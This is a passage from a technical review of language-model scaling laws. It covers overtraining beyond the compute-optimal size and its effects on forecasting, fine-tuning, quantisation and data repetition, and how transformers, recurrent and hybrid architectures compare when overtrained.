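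How parameters are counted also affects the ratio of tokens to parameters for small dense models. The smallest Olmicro model has 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter if embeddings are excluded, but about 1,540 if they are included.

A higher ratio of tokens to parameters also does not guarantee a better model. Ai2 compared Olmicro 2.7B with SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. Their average benchmark scores were 56.5 and 56.7. The two models differ in architecture and data, so the comparison does not show that SmolLM3's extra training was wasted.

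### What this means for forecasts

Forecasters often plot a model's capability against its training compute. On such a plot, an overtrained model makes compute look less useful than it is, because the developer used part of it to make the model cheaper to run.

Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients put the optimum for that budget at about 81 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, with a loss 0.054 nats lower than Llama 3 8B's. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* gives a similar estimate of 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. As calculated earlier, an optimal model could match the loss of Llama 3 8B with 18% of the compute. A forecaster who treats Llama 3 8B as typical of its budget would overestimate the compute needed for that loss by a factor of about 5.5.

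Training past the optimum can also hide progress in training methods. Llama 3 8B scored 69.4% on MMLU, only about two percentage points above Chinchilla, using about 1.25 times as much compute. But it is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size, so much of the improvement from two years of better data and methods probably went into making the model smaller. Comparing only scores and compute misses that improvement. The comparison is rough, because the Llama score comes from a fine-tuned model.

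Comparing models within one family can produce the opposite error. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 53 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and was also trained much closer to the optimum. With the corrected coefficients, the predicted loss above the irreducible loss falls between these two models as if it were proportional to C^−0.25, but only as C^−0.18 along the compute-optimal frontier. Extending the family's trend to larger budgets would therefore overestimate the improvement, because a model already near the optimum cannot gain much by moving closer.

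Model families with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters largely avoid this problem. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. However, that trend describes models trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, so it would underestimate the score of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

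Distilled models need a different correction, because their own training compute leaves out the larger model they learned from and so may understate what it took to reach their capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. This shows how quickly a capability becomes cheap to run, but not how much training compute it requires, because small models may catch up through distillation, longer training or better methods.

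## What overtraining costs in fine-tuning, quantisation and data

An overtrained model's pretraining loss keeps falling with more training text, but developers usually change the model before releasing it. They fine-tune it for particular uses, and they or their users often quantise it (store its weights in fewer bits). Several experiments suggest that models tolerate such changes less well after long pretraining. Overtraining also requires a lot of text, and the supply of good text is limited.

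### Fine-tuning after very long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining a model for too long can make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. Their main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published copies of it saved during training (checkpoints). The researchers fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for teaching models to be helpful and harmless, and chose the best learning rate for each.

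The checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the science questions in ARC. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. When the team taught the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, but scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

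The team saw no such drop in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This does not rule out a drop in larger models, because those models saw at most about 430 tokens per parameter, while the drop in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. A 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more in models with longer pretraining, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. At first, more pretraining improved the noisy models too, but beyond a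 certain token count it made them worse. With more noise, this happened at a lower token count.

Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But noise then disturbs that pattern too, which adds at least 2wvσ to the error, where w is the network's width and v is the variance of the noise. Learning patterns weaker than 2wv therefore raises the error overall, and the network learns these patterns last.

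Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern as adding noise. Results were more mixed when each model used its own best learning rate. With longer pretraining, performance eventually fell on only two of the six fine-tuning tasks, but perplexity on general web text eventually rose after fine-tuning on four of the six. Most of the damage was therefore to what the models had learned before fine-tuning. A lower learning rate can protect that knowledge, but the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

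### Whether learning-rate decay is to blame

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. They explain this through sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's current parameters. With a high learning rate, training cannot settle in a very sharp region because each step overshoots. As the learning rate falls, the model can move into sharper regions, where later changes to the parameters do more damage.

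They tested this on SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). The developers of both models held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. For SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

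In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a final learning rate decay, then fine-tuned each one at its best learning rate. The table compares the results without decay to the best result from any schedule with decay.

| Model trained without decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | Average score after fine-tuning (points) |
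|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did better after fine-tuning even though its pretraining loss was 0.127 nats higher. The score gains were small but appeared in every setting. Adding a 500-billion-token training stage to the heavily overtrained 1-billion-parameter model increased its gain to 1.4 points. The experiment shows that the schedule matters, but not how results change as pretraining gets longer.

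Springer's small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, so the final learning rate cannot explain why the longer runs were more sensitive. But they were trained with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so the longer runs took more steps at low learning rates. Their greater sensitivity could come from those steps, the extra text, or both.

### Overtrained models compared with larger ones

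In the repeated-sampling experiments of Roberts and colleagues, overtrained models were still better than larger conventional ones after fine-tuning on all three tasks. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower after fine-tuning but still well above the conventional one. When they fine-tuned on the answers alone for ARC-Easy, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, reached 8.2%, while the best conventional model, with 455 million, reached 3.4%.

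This result is compatible with Springer's, because a model can get worse over its last trillion training tokens and still be a better use of compute than a larger model. Roberts and colleagues also scored each model only on the task they had fine-tuned it for, so they could not tell whether it had forgotten anything else.

Another response is to mix general text into the fine-tuning data, a practice called replay. Developers normally use replay to limit forgetting, but in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that it also improved performance on the new task. In tests with 150-million-parameter models, fine-tuning without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much task data to reach the same loss. Those models were barely overtrained, at about 27 tokens per parameter. Replay also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a heavily overtrained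 family. Its success at web navigation rose by 4.5% and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. These comparisons did not vary the length of pretraining, so replay might help a compute-optimal model just as much.

Kotha and Liang also found that introducing the task data during the final learning-rate decay was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning on it afterwards. They recommend that developers release a checkpoint from before the decay, which would also fit Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

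### Quantisation and the number of tokens per parameter

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 3 or 4 bits afterwards saves memory and speeds up text generation, which is especially useful for small models that run on phones and laptops. Rounding also changes every weight slightly, much like the noise in Springer's experiments.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much this raises the loss. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which gives ratios up to about 870 tokens per parameter, and then rounded the weights. The increase in loss followed

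damage = K × (D^p / N^q) × e^(−b/b₀)

Here b is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and K, p, q and b₀ are positive fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as b falls. Because p and q are similar, the damage at a given b depends mainly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. At a fixed training budget, a model s times smaller than optimal has s² times as many tokens per parameter, so its damage is about s^(2p) times as large.

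Extra text therefore has two opposite effects on a quantised model. Increasing D by 1% lowers the data term, B/D^β, by β% of its value and raises the damage by p% of its value. More text starts to hurt when the second effect exceeds the first, which happens at

D = [βB × N^q × e^(b/b₀) / (pK)]^(1/(β + p))

Each extra bit multiplies this limit by a constant factor, so a model rounded to 4 bits can usefully train on more text than one rounded to 3. If p and q are equal, the limit rises more slowly than model size, so larger models reach it at fewer tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues found that their smallest model's loss after rounding eventually rose with more pretraining. They checked their laws on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so applying the limit to current models is a long extrapolation.

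Developers can also train a model in low precision from the start, which lets its weights adapt. Kumar and colleagues treat low precision as reducing the effective number of parameters. They find that the best training precision is generally independent of the compute budget, but when model size is fixed, it rises slowly as compute grows. The increase makes sense for overtrained models, because most of their reducible loss already comes from having too few parameters.

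*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) adds a reduction in the effective amount of data when rounding affects the backward pass. In the additive loss formula, that reduction should raise an overtrained model's loss relatively little, because its data term is small.

### A different schedule weakens the quantisation result

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that Kumar's experiments confused the effect of more text with the effect of the learning-rate schedule. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantisation rose quickly at the beginning of training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered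 the learning rate at the end. Under a law based only on tokens per parameter, the damage would have risen steadily.

They then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and started separate learning-rate decays at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The resulting models were trained on 75 to 625 tokens per parameter, but 4-bit rounding damaged them all by similar amounts.

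In their most direct test, they repeated part of Kumar's experiment with two learning-rate schedules. With the original cosine schedule, the damage from rounding increased noticeably with the amount of training text. With a constant learning rate and a short final decay, the damage stayed stable for a 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly for a 70-million-parameter one, and the loss before rounding could also be lower. Longer training can still increase the damage in very small models, but Kumar's formula probably overstates the effect for developers who use the newer schedule. The result also makes it more likely that the schedule explains part of Springer's progressive sensitivity, although fine-tuning changes a model in a more structured way than rounding does.

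Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can reduce the damage further. In the larger OLMo 2 models, the average of several final training runs lost less from 3-bit rounding than any of those runs alone. The released SmolLM3 combines two checkpoints in a 90:10 ratio and was likewise more robust than either.

### Repeating text when the supply is limited

The third cost arises when a developer wants to train on more tokens than the available text contains. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four epochs were almost as useful as the same amount of new text. Beyond that, each further pass was worth less. They describe this by replacing D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data:

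D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then equivalent to about 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 to about 10.5. However many times the model sees the text, the effective amount cannot exceed about 16 times U. The law makes a similar correction to the number of parameters.

By this formula, repeating data raises a heavily overtrained model's loss very little. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla coefficients give a data term of only 0.031 nats. Getting those tokens from four passes over 3.75 trillion distinct ones would add less than 0.001 nats. Sixteen passes over about 0.94 trillion would add 0.005 nats, a tenth of the loss already added by using a model so much smaller than optimal for its compute budget.

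This estimate is too favourable, because the law assumes that another epoch always helps at least a little. In practice, too many epochs cause overfitting and the loss rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* therefore keeps the ordinary formula, with D = UR, and adds a term for overfitting:

overfitting = H × (R − 1)^x × (N/U^y)^z

H, x, y and z are fitted constants. The term is zero for a single epoch and increases with the number of epochs and the size of the model. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) compared this form with two other recent proposals in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* and found that it generally fitted better. One of those proposals, by Qin and colleagues, keeps the idea of effective data but makes R* smaller for larger models. In both laws, small models tolerate repetition better than large ones,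 so although overtraining requires more tokens per parameter, the smaller model can also reuse its text more often.

The best text also runs out first. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into six groups by quality and trained models on mixtures that repeated the better groups more often. In two runs with 850-million-parameter models, one mixture repeated the best 5% of the text about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The models performed similarly at first, but the one with more repetition finished with a higher loss. Ordinary scaling laws fitted to small models underestimated the loss of larger ones trained on such mixtures.

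Liu and colleagues instead estimate how much information a model gains from each group. Better text contains more information per token, but each repetition adds less than the one before. They fitted this law to models trained at 3.6 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. It predicted the loss of larger models and new mixtures with an average error of 0.15%, and it also worked well at 25 times the optimal ratio. According to the law, a 2.5-billion-parameter model should take almost all its training text from the best fifth of the collection, with the top 5% repeated about ten times and the next 15% about three times. That mixture beat four others in a test. Repeating good text a moderate number of times can therefore work better than using weaker text once.

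### When text is fixed and compute is plentiful

Baron and colleagues ask how a developer should use far more compute than one pass over the available text requires. They trained models of 30 to 398 million parameters on sets of 25 to 400 million distinct tokens, mostly for 2 to 64 epochs. Earlier recipes failed in this setting. With 100 million distinct tokens, for example, their version of the previous recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and more compute than that raised the predicted loss.

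They trace the problem partly to weight decay, which limits overfitting. Earlier recipes left it fixed, but the best value in their runs rose by about 58% each time the number of epochs doubled and by about 32% each time the model doubled in size. They also trained several models with different random seeds and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Averaging cancels some of each model's separate errors, so an ensemble adds parameters without the extra overfitting of a single larger model. Together, the two changes lowered the loss to 3.27 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. As the compute budget grew, the best model size and number of epochs levelled off, and most of the extra compute went into more models.

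Some of the same researchers extrapolated this law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOPs in a blog post, *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026). Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters for 5 trillion tokens. The extrapolated law gives a compute-optimal number about 7,000 times as high, or about 1.7 quadrillion.

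The ratio of 7,000 compares plans with very different compute budgets. Training 250 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 13,000 times less than the other plan's 10²⁹. At 10²⁹ FLOPs and with unlimited text, the 20-to-1 rule would give about 29 trillion parameters, which reduces the ratio to about 60.

The 1.7 quadrillion parameters are also the total across every model in the ensemble. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the budget is enough to train them for only about two epochs, but the post describes several. The figures are consistent if the total also counts snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in the same run and included in the average. The separately trained models would then have fewer than 1.7 quadrillion parameters in total.

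The extrapolation also extends to a data set 12,500 times larger than any in the experiments and a budget a billion times larger than the largest one tested. The result is therefore better evidence that the best number of parameters keeps rising when the amount of text is fixed than it is for any particular parameter count.

This advice seems to contradict overtraining, but the two address different shortages.

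| Approach | What is scarce | What the developer can spend more of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Training compute | New text | About 20 tokens per parameter |
| Overtraining | Compute or memory for serving | Training compute and text | A smaller model with longer training |
| Baron and colleagues | Distinct text | Training compute | Larger models, more epochs and several models |

Baron's calculation includes only training compute. Running 1.7 quadrillion parameters would take more than 200,000 times as much compute per token as running Llama 3 8B, so the plan would suit a model with many users poorly. An overtrained small model takes much less compute to run, but once its loss is near the lowest its size allows, more epochs on the same text cannot lower it much. A developer short of both text and serving compute could in principle train large models first and then distil them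 into a small one.

General web text is not yet scarce enough to justify training several models. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second model becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOPs, where U is the number of tokens in the collection. For 15 trillion tokens, that is 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, roughly 4,000 times the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. For a specialised collection of 100 million tokens, it is only 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, an amount of compute available to many developers.

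## What it means for an architecture to scale worse off the frontier

A neural network's architecture is what its layers compute and how they pass information between tokens. Almost all the figures so far are for dense transformers. Recurrent models, one alternative, carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as transformers do. The claim that transformers scale worse than such alternatives when overtrained could mean any of four things.

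| Claim | Meaning | Visible as |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Higher loss at every ratio of tokens to parameters | Higher curves throughout |
| Exponent | Loss falls more slowly with compute at a fixed ratio | A flatter line of loss against compute |
| Curvature | At fixed compute, loss rises faster as a model gets smaller than its own optimum | A narrower isoFLOP curve |
| Location | The compute-optimal model is larger, so a given small model is further from the optimum | An isoFLOP minimum at a larger size |

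Only curvature describes how well an architecture tolerates a given offset from its optimal size, but the location of the optimum can matter just as much to a developer who needs a model of a particular size.

### How the claims come apart in the loss formula

Suppose a new architecture has the corrected Chinchilla exponents, but its A and B are both 10% lower. The optimal model size, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, is then the same as before. Both terms of the reducible loss shrink by 10%, so the penalty for a model smaller than optimal also shrinks by 10% and remains the same share of the reducible loss. The new architecture's isoFLOP curve looks flatter on a plot in nats, but only because its reducible loss is 10% lower at every model size.

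The table compares this case with two others, using an 18-billion-parameter model at Chinchilla's budget.

| Change | Optimal size | Size offset of the 18B model | Its loss (nats) | Its penalty (nats) | Penalty as share of reducible loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72B | 4.0 | 1.994 | 0.0195 | 12.4% |
| A and B 10% lower | 72B | 4.0 | 1.976 | 0.0175 | 12.4% |
| Only A 10% lower | 62B | 3.5 | 1.981 | 0.0147 | 9.9% |
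| Only B 10% lower | 83B | 4.6 | 1.989 | 0.0227 | 15.2% |

When only A falls, the architecture needs fewer parameters for the same result. The optimal size is proportional to A^(1/(α + β)), so it falls by 14%. The 18-billion-parameter model's penalty falls by 25%, mostly because the model is now closer to the optimal size. The penalty at any given size offset is still the same share of the reducible loss, so the relative curvature has not changed.

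When only B falls, the architecture learns more from each token and the optimal model size rises. The small model's penalty grows by 17%, even though its loss falls. A developer who compared only penalties would reject this architecture, although it has lower loss at every size.

The exponent and the curvature can also vary independently. The additive formula links them, because the penalty for a small offset is about ½αβ(ln s)² of the reducible loss, but the interaction between model size and data breaks this link. For example, an architecture with α = β = 0.36 and γ = 1 and another with α = β = 0.72 and γ = 0.5 both have a reducible loss that falls as C^−0.18 at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. But the penalty for a model a quarter of the optimal size is 13% of the reducible loss for the first architecture and 24% for the second. Plotting loss against compute at several ratios gives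 parallel lines with the same slope for both architectures. Only the spacing between the lines differs, so equal slopes are not evidence of equal curvature.

An architecture with smaller coefficients A and B can appear to have a worse exponent if the fit omits the irreducible loss E. As in the reports of sub-scaling, such a fit gives a lower exponent when the reducible loss is a smaller share of the total. Lowering A and B by 10% reduces that share, and the measured exponent at Chinchilla's budget drops by about 9%.

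### What a set of training runs can distinguish

Researchers often train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. These runs can measure an architecture's loss at that ratio, but they can hardly separate A from B. Near Chinchilla's ratio, lowering both coefficients by 10% gives almost the same losses as lowering A alone by 20%, because the two terms are about equal and their exponents are close. But lowering A alone makes the compute-optimal model 27% smaller, while lowering both doesn't change its size.

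In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem gets worse as α and β approach each other. They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, scaling laws predicted new losses better when fitted to runs that varied model size and amount of text independently than when fitted to runs at fixed tokens-per-parameter ratios. By their test, 13 of 24 published designs had too narrow a spread of ratios, although most of those fell only moderately short.

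Fitting a separate formula to each architecture is also risky. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate formula to each of five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fitted α ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, but leaving out single runs changed the coefficients greatly while barely changing the predicted losses. They got more stable results by giving all the optimisers the same exponents and estimating two multipliers for each, one for the effective number of parameters and one for the effective amount of text. This more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a larger model.

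The newer optimisers mostly helped models learn more from the same text. In one model family, training with an optimiser called Muon was equivalent to training with the standard AdamW on 2.1 times as many tokens, but Muon had almost no effect on the effective number of parameters. This corresponds to a lower B, which by the formula makes the compute-optimal model about 40% larger, so a given small model becomes more overtrained. The exact factors are uncertain because Kricheli and colleagues found that these runs, too, covered too few ratios.

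Researchers disagree about whether exponents can differ. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for current language models, and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. If so, and if the additive formula holds, architectures cannot differ in relative curvature either. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent changed with the optimiser in random-feature regression, a simplified model of learning, but they leave open whether the result applies to large language models.

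### Attention costs that 6ND leaves out

The estimate C = 6ND leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in its context. A typical layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so its parameter cost is 24d² FLOPs per token in the forward pass. With a context of T tokens, attention takes about 2Td FLOPs to score the other tokens and another 2Td to combine their contents. The ratio of attention cost to parameter cost is therefore

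4Td / 24d² = T / (6d)

Language models use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. Counting only the comparisons with earlier tokens halves the ratio to T/(12d). The backward pass increases both parts of the compute in the same proportion, so the ratio also applies to training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed count that includes the same factor of one half and agrees with this estimate apart from small terms.

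At a width of 1,024 and a context of 8,192 tokens, attention takes 1.33 times as much compute as the parameters, or 0.67 times as much with causal masking counted. Attention takes the largest share of compute in small models because they are narrow. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of width to depth should stay roughly fixed as models grow, so smaller models have smaller widths. The table assumes a width of 128 times the number of layers and counts causal masking.

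| Width | Parameters | Attention cost relative to parameter cost, context 8,192 | Affordable tokens relative to C/(6N), context 8,192 | Same, context 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 13M | 1.33 | 43% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 101M | 0.67 | 60% | 86% |
| 2,048 | 805M | 0.33 | 75% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 6.4B | 0.17 | 86% | 96% |

Small transformers therefore get far fewer tokens from a compute budget than 6ND suggests. Whether this steepens the small side of their isoFLOP curves depends on β and on the models' shapes. A smaller model loses a larger share of its tokens, but it also has more text than it can use well, so each lost token matters less. With β near one third and a fixed ratio of width to depth, these effects almost cancel. At 10²⁰ FLOPs and a context of 8,192, the corrected Chinchilla coefficients imply that attention adds 0.039 nats to the loss at the optimal size of about 850 million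 parameters and 0.034 nats at an eighth of that size, so it mostly raises the curve rather than steepening it. If small models had as many layers as large ones, they would be even narrower, and the curve would steepen slightly.

The disadvantage of attention for small transformers is clearer when the target loss is fixed. In the same example, attention raises the compute needed to match the optimal loss from 1.26 to 1.34 times the optimum for a half-size model, and from 4.5 to 5.1 times for a quarter-size one. A recurrent model avoids this increase because its compute per token does not depend on context length.

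These figures come from the formulas, not from measurements, and the formulas probably miss part of the effect. Beck and colleagues found that the compute-optimal transformer became markedly smaller as the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, while the optimal size of xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, changed little. The calculation above predicts that the transformer would shrink by only about 5%.

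### Tuning and the choice of runs

The best training settings change as a model trains on more text. *Power Lines* reports that in tests at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, the best batch size grew roughly as D^0.4 regardless of model size, where D is the number of training tokens. With ten times as much text, the best batch size is therefore about 2.5 times as large. If the batch size and learning rate stay the same instead, the paper's formula implies that the same increase in text lowers the best weight decay by a factor of about three.

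Some of these settings affect the loss more than others when mistuned. Tuning the weight decay lowered the loss by only 0.005 nats for a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, while a batch four times too large raised the loss by 0.036 nats for a 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

A poorly chosen learning rate can raise the loss as much as overtraining does. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard procedure for comparing architectures. They used small runs to predict the best learning rate for a one-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, then trained it on about 130 tokens per parameter. The best rate was 3.6 times the predicted one and lowered the loss by 0.024 nats. By the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the entire penalty for overtraining at that ratio and budget is about 0.025 nats. An architecture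 tested with settings borrowed from another could therefore seem to tolerate overtraining badly when it was only badly tuned. Runs with lower learning rates also had lower loss until the final decay, so comparing unfinished runs would have led to the wrong choice of rate.

Even for transformers alone, the fitted exponents depend on which runs researchers include. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers on 350 billion tokens each. Their estimates of *a*, the exponent for the optimal model size, ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the fitting method, the learning-rate schedule and the part of training they used. When they kept only five model sizes from Hoffmann's data, the estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.61. A difference of 0.1 between two architectures is hard to interpret if the choice of runs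 can change the exponent by that much within a single architecture.

Comparing a deep model of one architecture with a wide model of another would also mix up the effects of shape and architecture. In the Gemstones runs, deep, narrow models reached a lower loss for the same FLOPs, but wide, shallow ones reached a given loss in fewer GPU hours, partly because of how the team divided the work between chips.

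### Equal parameters and serving cost

Two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of memory to serve, because a transformer's KV cache grows with the context and a recurrent model's memory does not. By Beck and colleagues' formulas, a standard attention layer with a width of 4,096 stores 8,192 numbers per token of context. An xLSTM layer of the same width, with eight heads that each have 512 value and 256 key dimensions, stores about 1.05 million numbers in total. The transformer layer needs more memory than the xLSTM layer after 128 tokens, and 64 times as much at 8,192 tokens. Many transformers share keys and values between heads to shrink the cache, and a fourfold reduction moves the crossover to about 510 tokens.

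Beck and colleagues found that, with one user and a 16,000-token prompt, a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM generated each token faster than a 160-million-parameter transformer. Developers overtrain mainly to make serving cheaper, so a recurrent model may need less overtraining to reach the same serving cost, especially with long contexts.

### What a fair comparison requires

Wang and colleagues' procedure covers much of what a fair test needs. It holds the data and tokenizer fixed, counts training FLOPs at the actual context length, and compares four to six model sizes at each of five budgets. Its most thorough version also retunes the learning rate and batch size for the new architecture. But its test of longer training uses one model size and one amount of text, which can reveal a difference in level but not in curvature. A test of curvature would need to go further:

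- Train each architecture at sizes on both sides of its own optimum, and down to at least a quarter of it, at several budgets. If both use the same grid of sizes, the grid may be off-centre for one of them, and Czech and colleagues showed that this biases the fitted minimum.
- Retune the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for each architecture at high as well as ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, and compare only finished runs.
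- Plot each penalty against the size offset from that architecture's own optimum, not against the number of parameters.
- Convert the penalty into the share of compute that an optimal model of the same architecture would need for the same loss. Dividing by the reducible loss is less reliable because, as Videau and colleagues note, E is hard to estimate. Raising E by one standard error in the corrected Chinchilla fit changes the 12.4% in the table above to 15.3%.
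- Repeat the analysis with some runs left out, to check that the difference between architectures is larger than the variation within each.

If the two curves coincide after these steps, neither architecture tolerates overtraining better, even if one has a lower loss at every size. If the curves differ by more than the variation within each architecture, and do so at several budgets, the same size offset harms one architecture more than the other.

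## Transformers against recurrent and hybrid models

In controlled comparisons, recurrent and hybrid models mostly reach a lower loss than transformers with the same training compute. The evidence that they also have a smaller penalty from overtraining is much weaker.

### Attention, recurrence and striping

An attention layer combines the contents of earlier tokens according to how well they match the current one, so it can retrieve any earlier detail in the context. A recurrent layer has only its fixed-size memory, called the state. In the simplest version, linear attention, the layer turns each token into a key k, a value v and a query q, then updates a matrix S and produces an output y:

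Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The update stores each value under its key, and multiplying the state by a query retrieves the values whose keys are similar to the query. The state can hold only a limited amount of information, so recurrent models have difficulty copying or looking up details from long texts.

Newer recurrent layers differ mainly in how they clear old contents from the state. In Mamba, the current token determines how quickly they fade. Gated DeltaNet also clears the space under the new key before it stores the new value:

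Sₜ = gₜSₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here gₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the state's old contents fade. With bₜ = 1, the bracket erases what the state stores under the key. In some versions bₜ can rise towards 2, which reverses the sign of those contents and lets the model track variables that swap values. Hyena, another alternative to attention, combines long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens) with gates that depend on the text.

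A striped hybrid places attention layers at regular intervals among recurrent layers. For example, if one attention layer follows every three recurrent layers, 25% of the layers are attention layers.

### The experiments and who ran them

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 models on The Pile, a mixed text collection. They compared a modern transformer with Hyena, Mamba and hybrids that combine Hyena or Mamba with attention. Attention made up about 8%, 25% or 50% of the hybrids' layers.

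Nguyen, Poli and colleagues trained over 300 smaller models for the DNA model Evo, with each nucleotide as one token (*Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*). The compute budgets and model sizes match the DNA experiments in the paper by Poli and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both. These are probably the same runs, so the two papers' DNA results count as one piece of evidence.

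Beck and colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models. The most recent comparison, *Olmo Hybrid* by Merrill, Li and colleagues, covers transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with 25% attention.

| Study | Data | Model sizes | Choice of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poli and colleagues | The Pile | 70M to 7B | Eight budgets, 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DNA of microbes and their viruses | 6M to 1B | Four budgets, 8 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
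| Beck and colleagues | Filtered web text | 80M to 7B | Five budgets, 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, plus runs at 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter |
| Merrill and colleagues | Olmo 3 training mix | 60M to 1B, plus a 7B model | 10 to 160 tokens per parameter |

Some of the researchers had a stake in the result. Three of the xLSTM paper's five authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code. Poli worked at Together AI, which released a hybrid model called StripedHyena.

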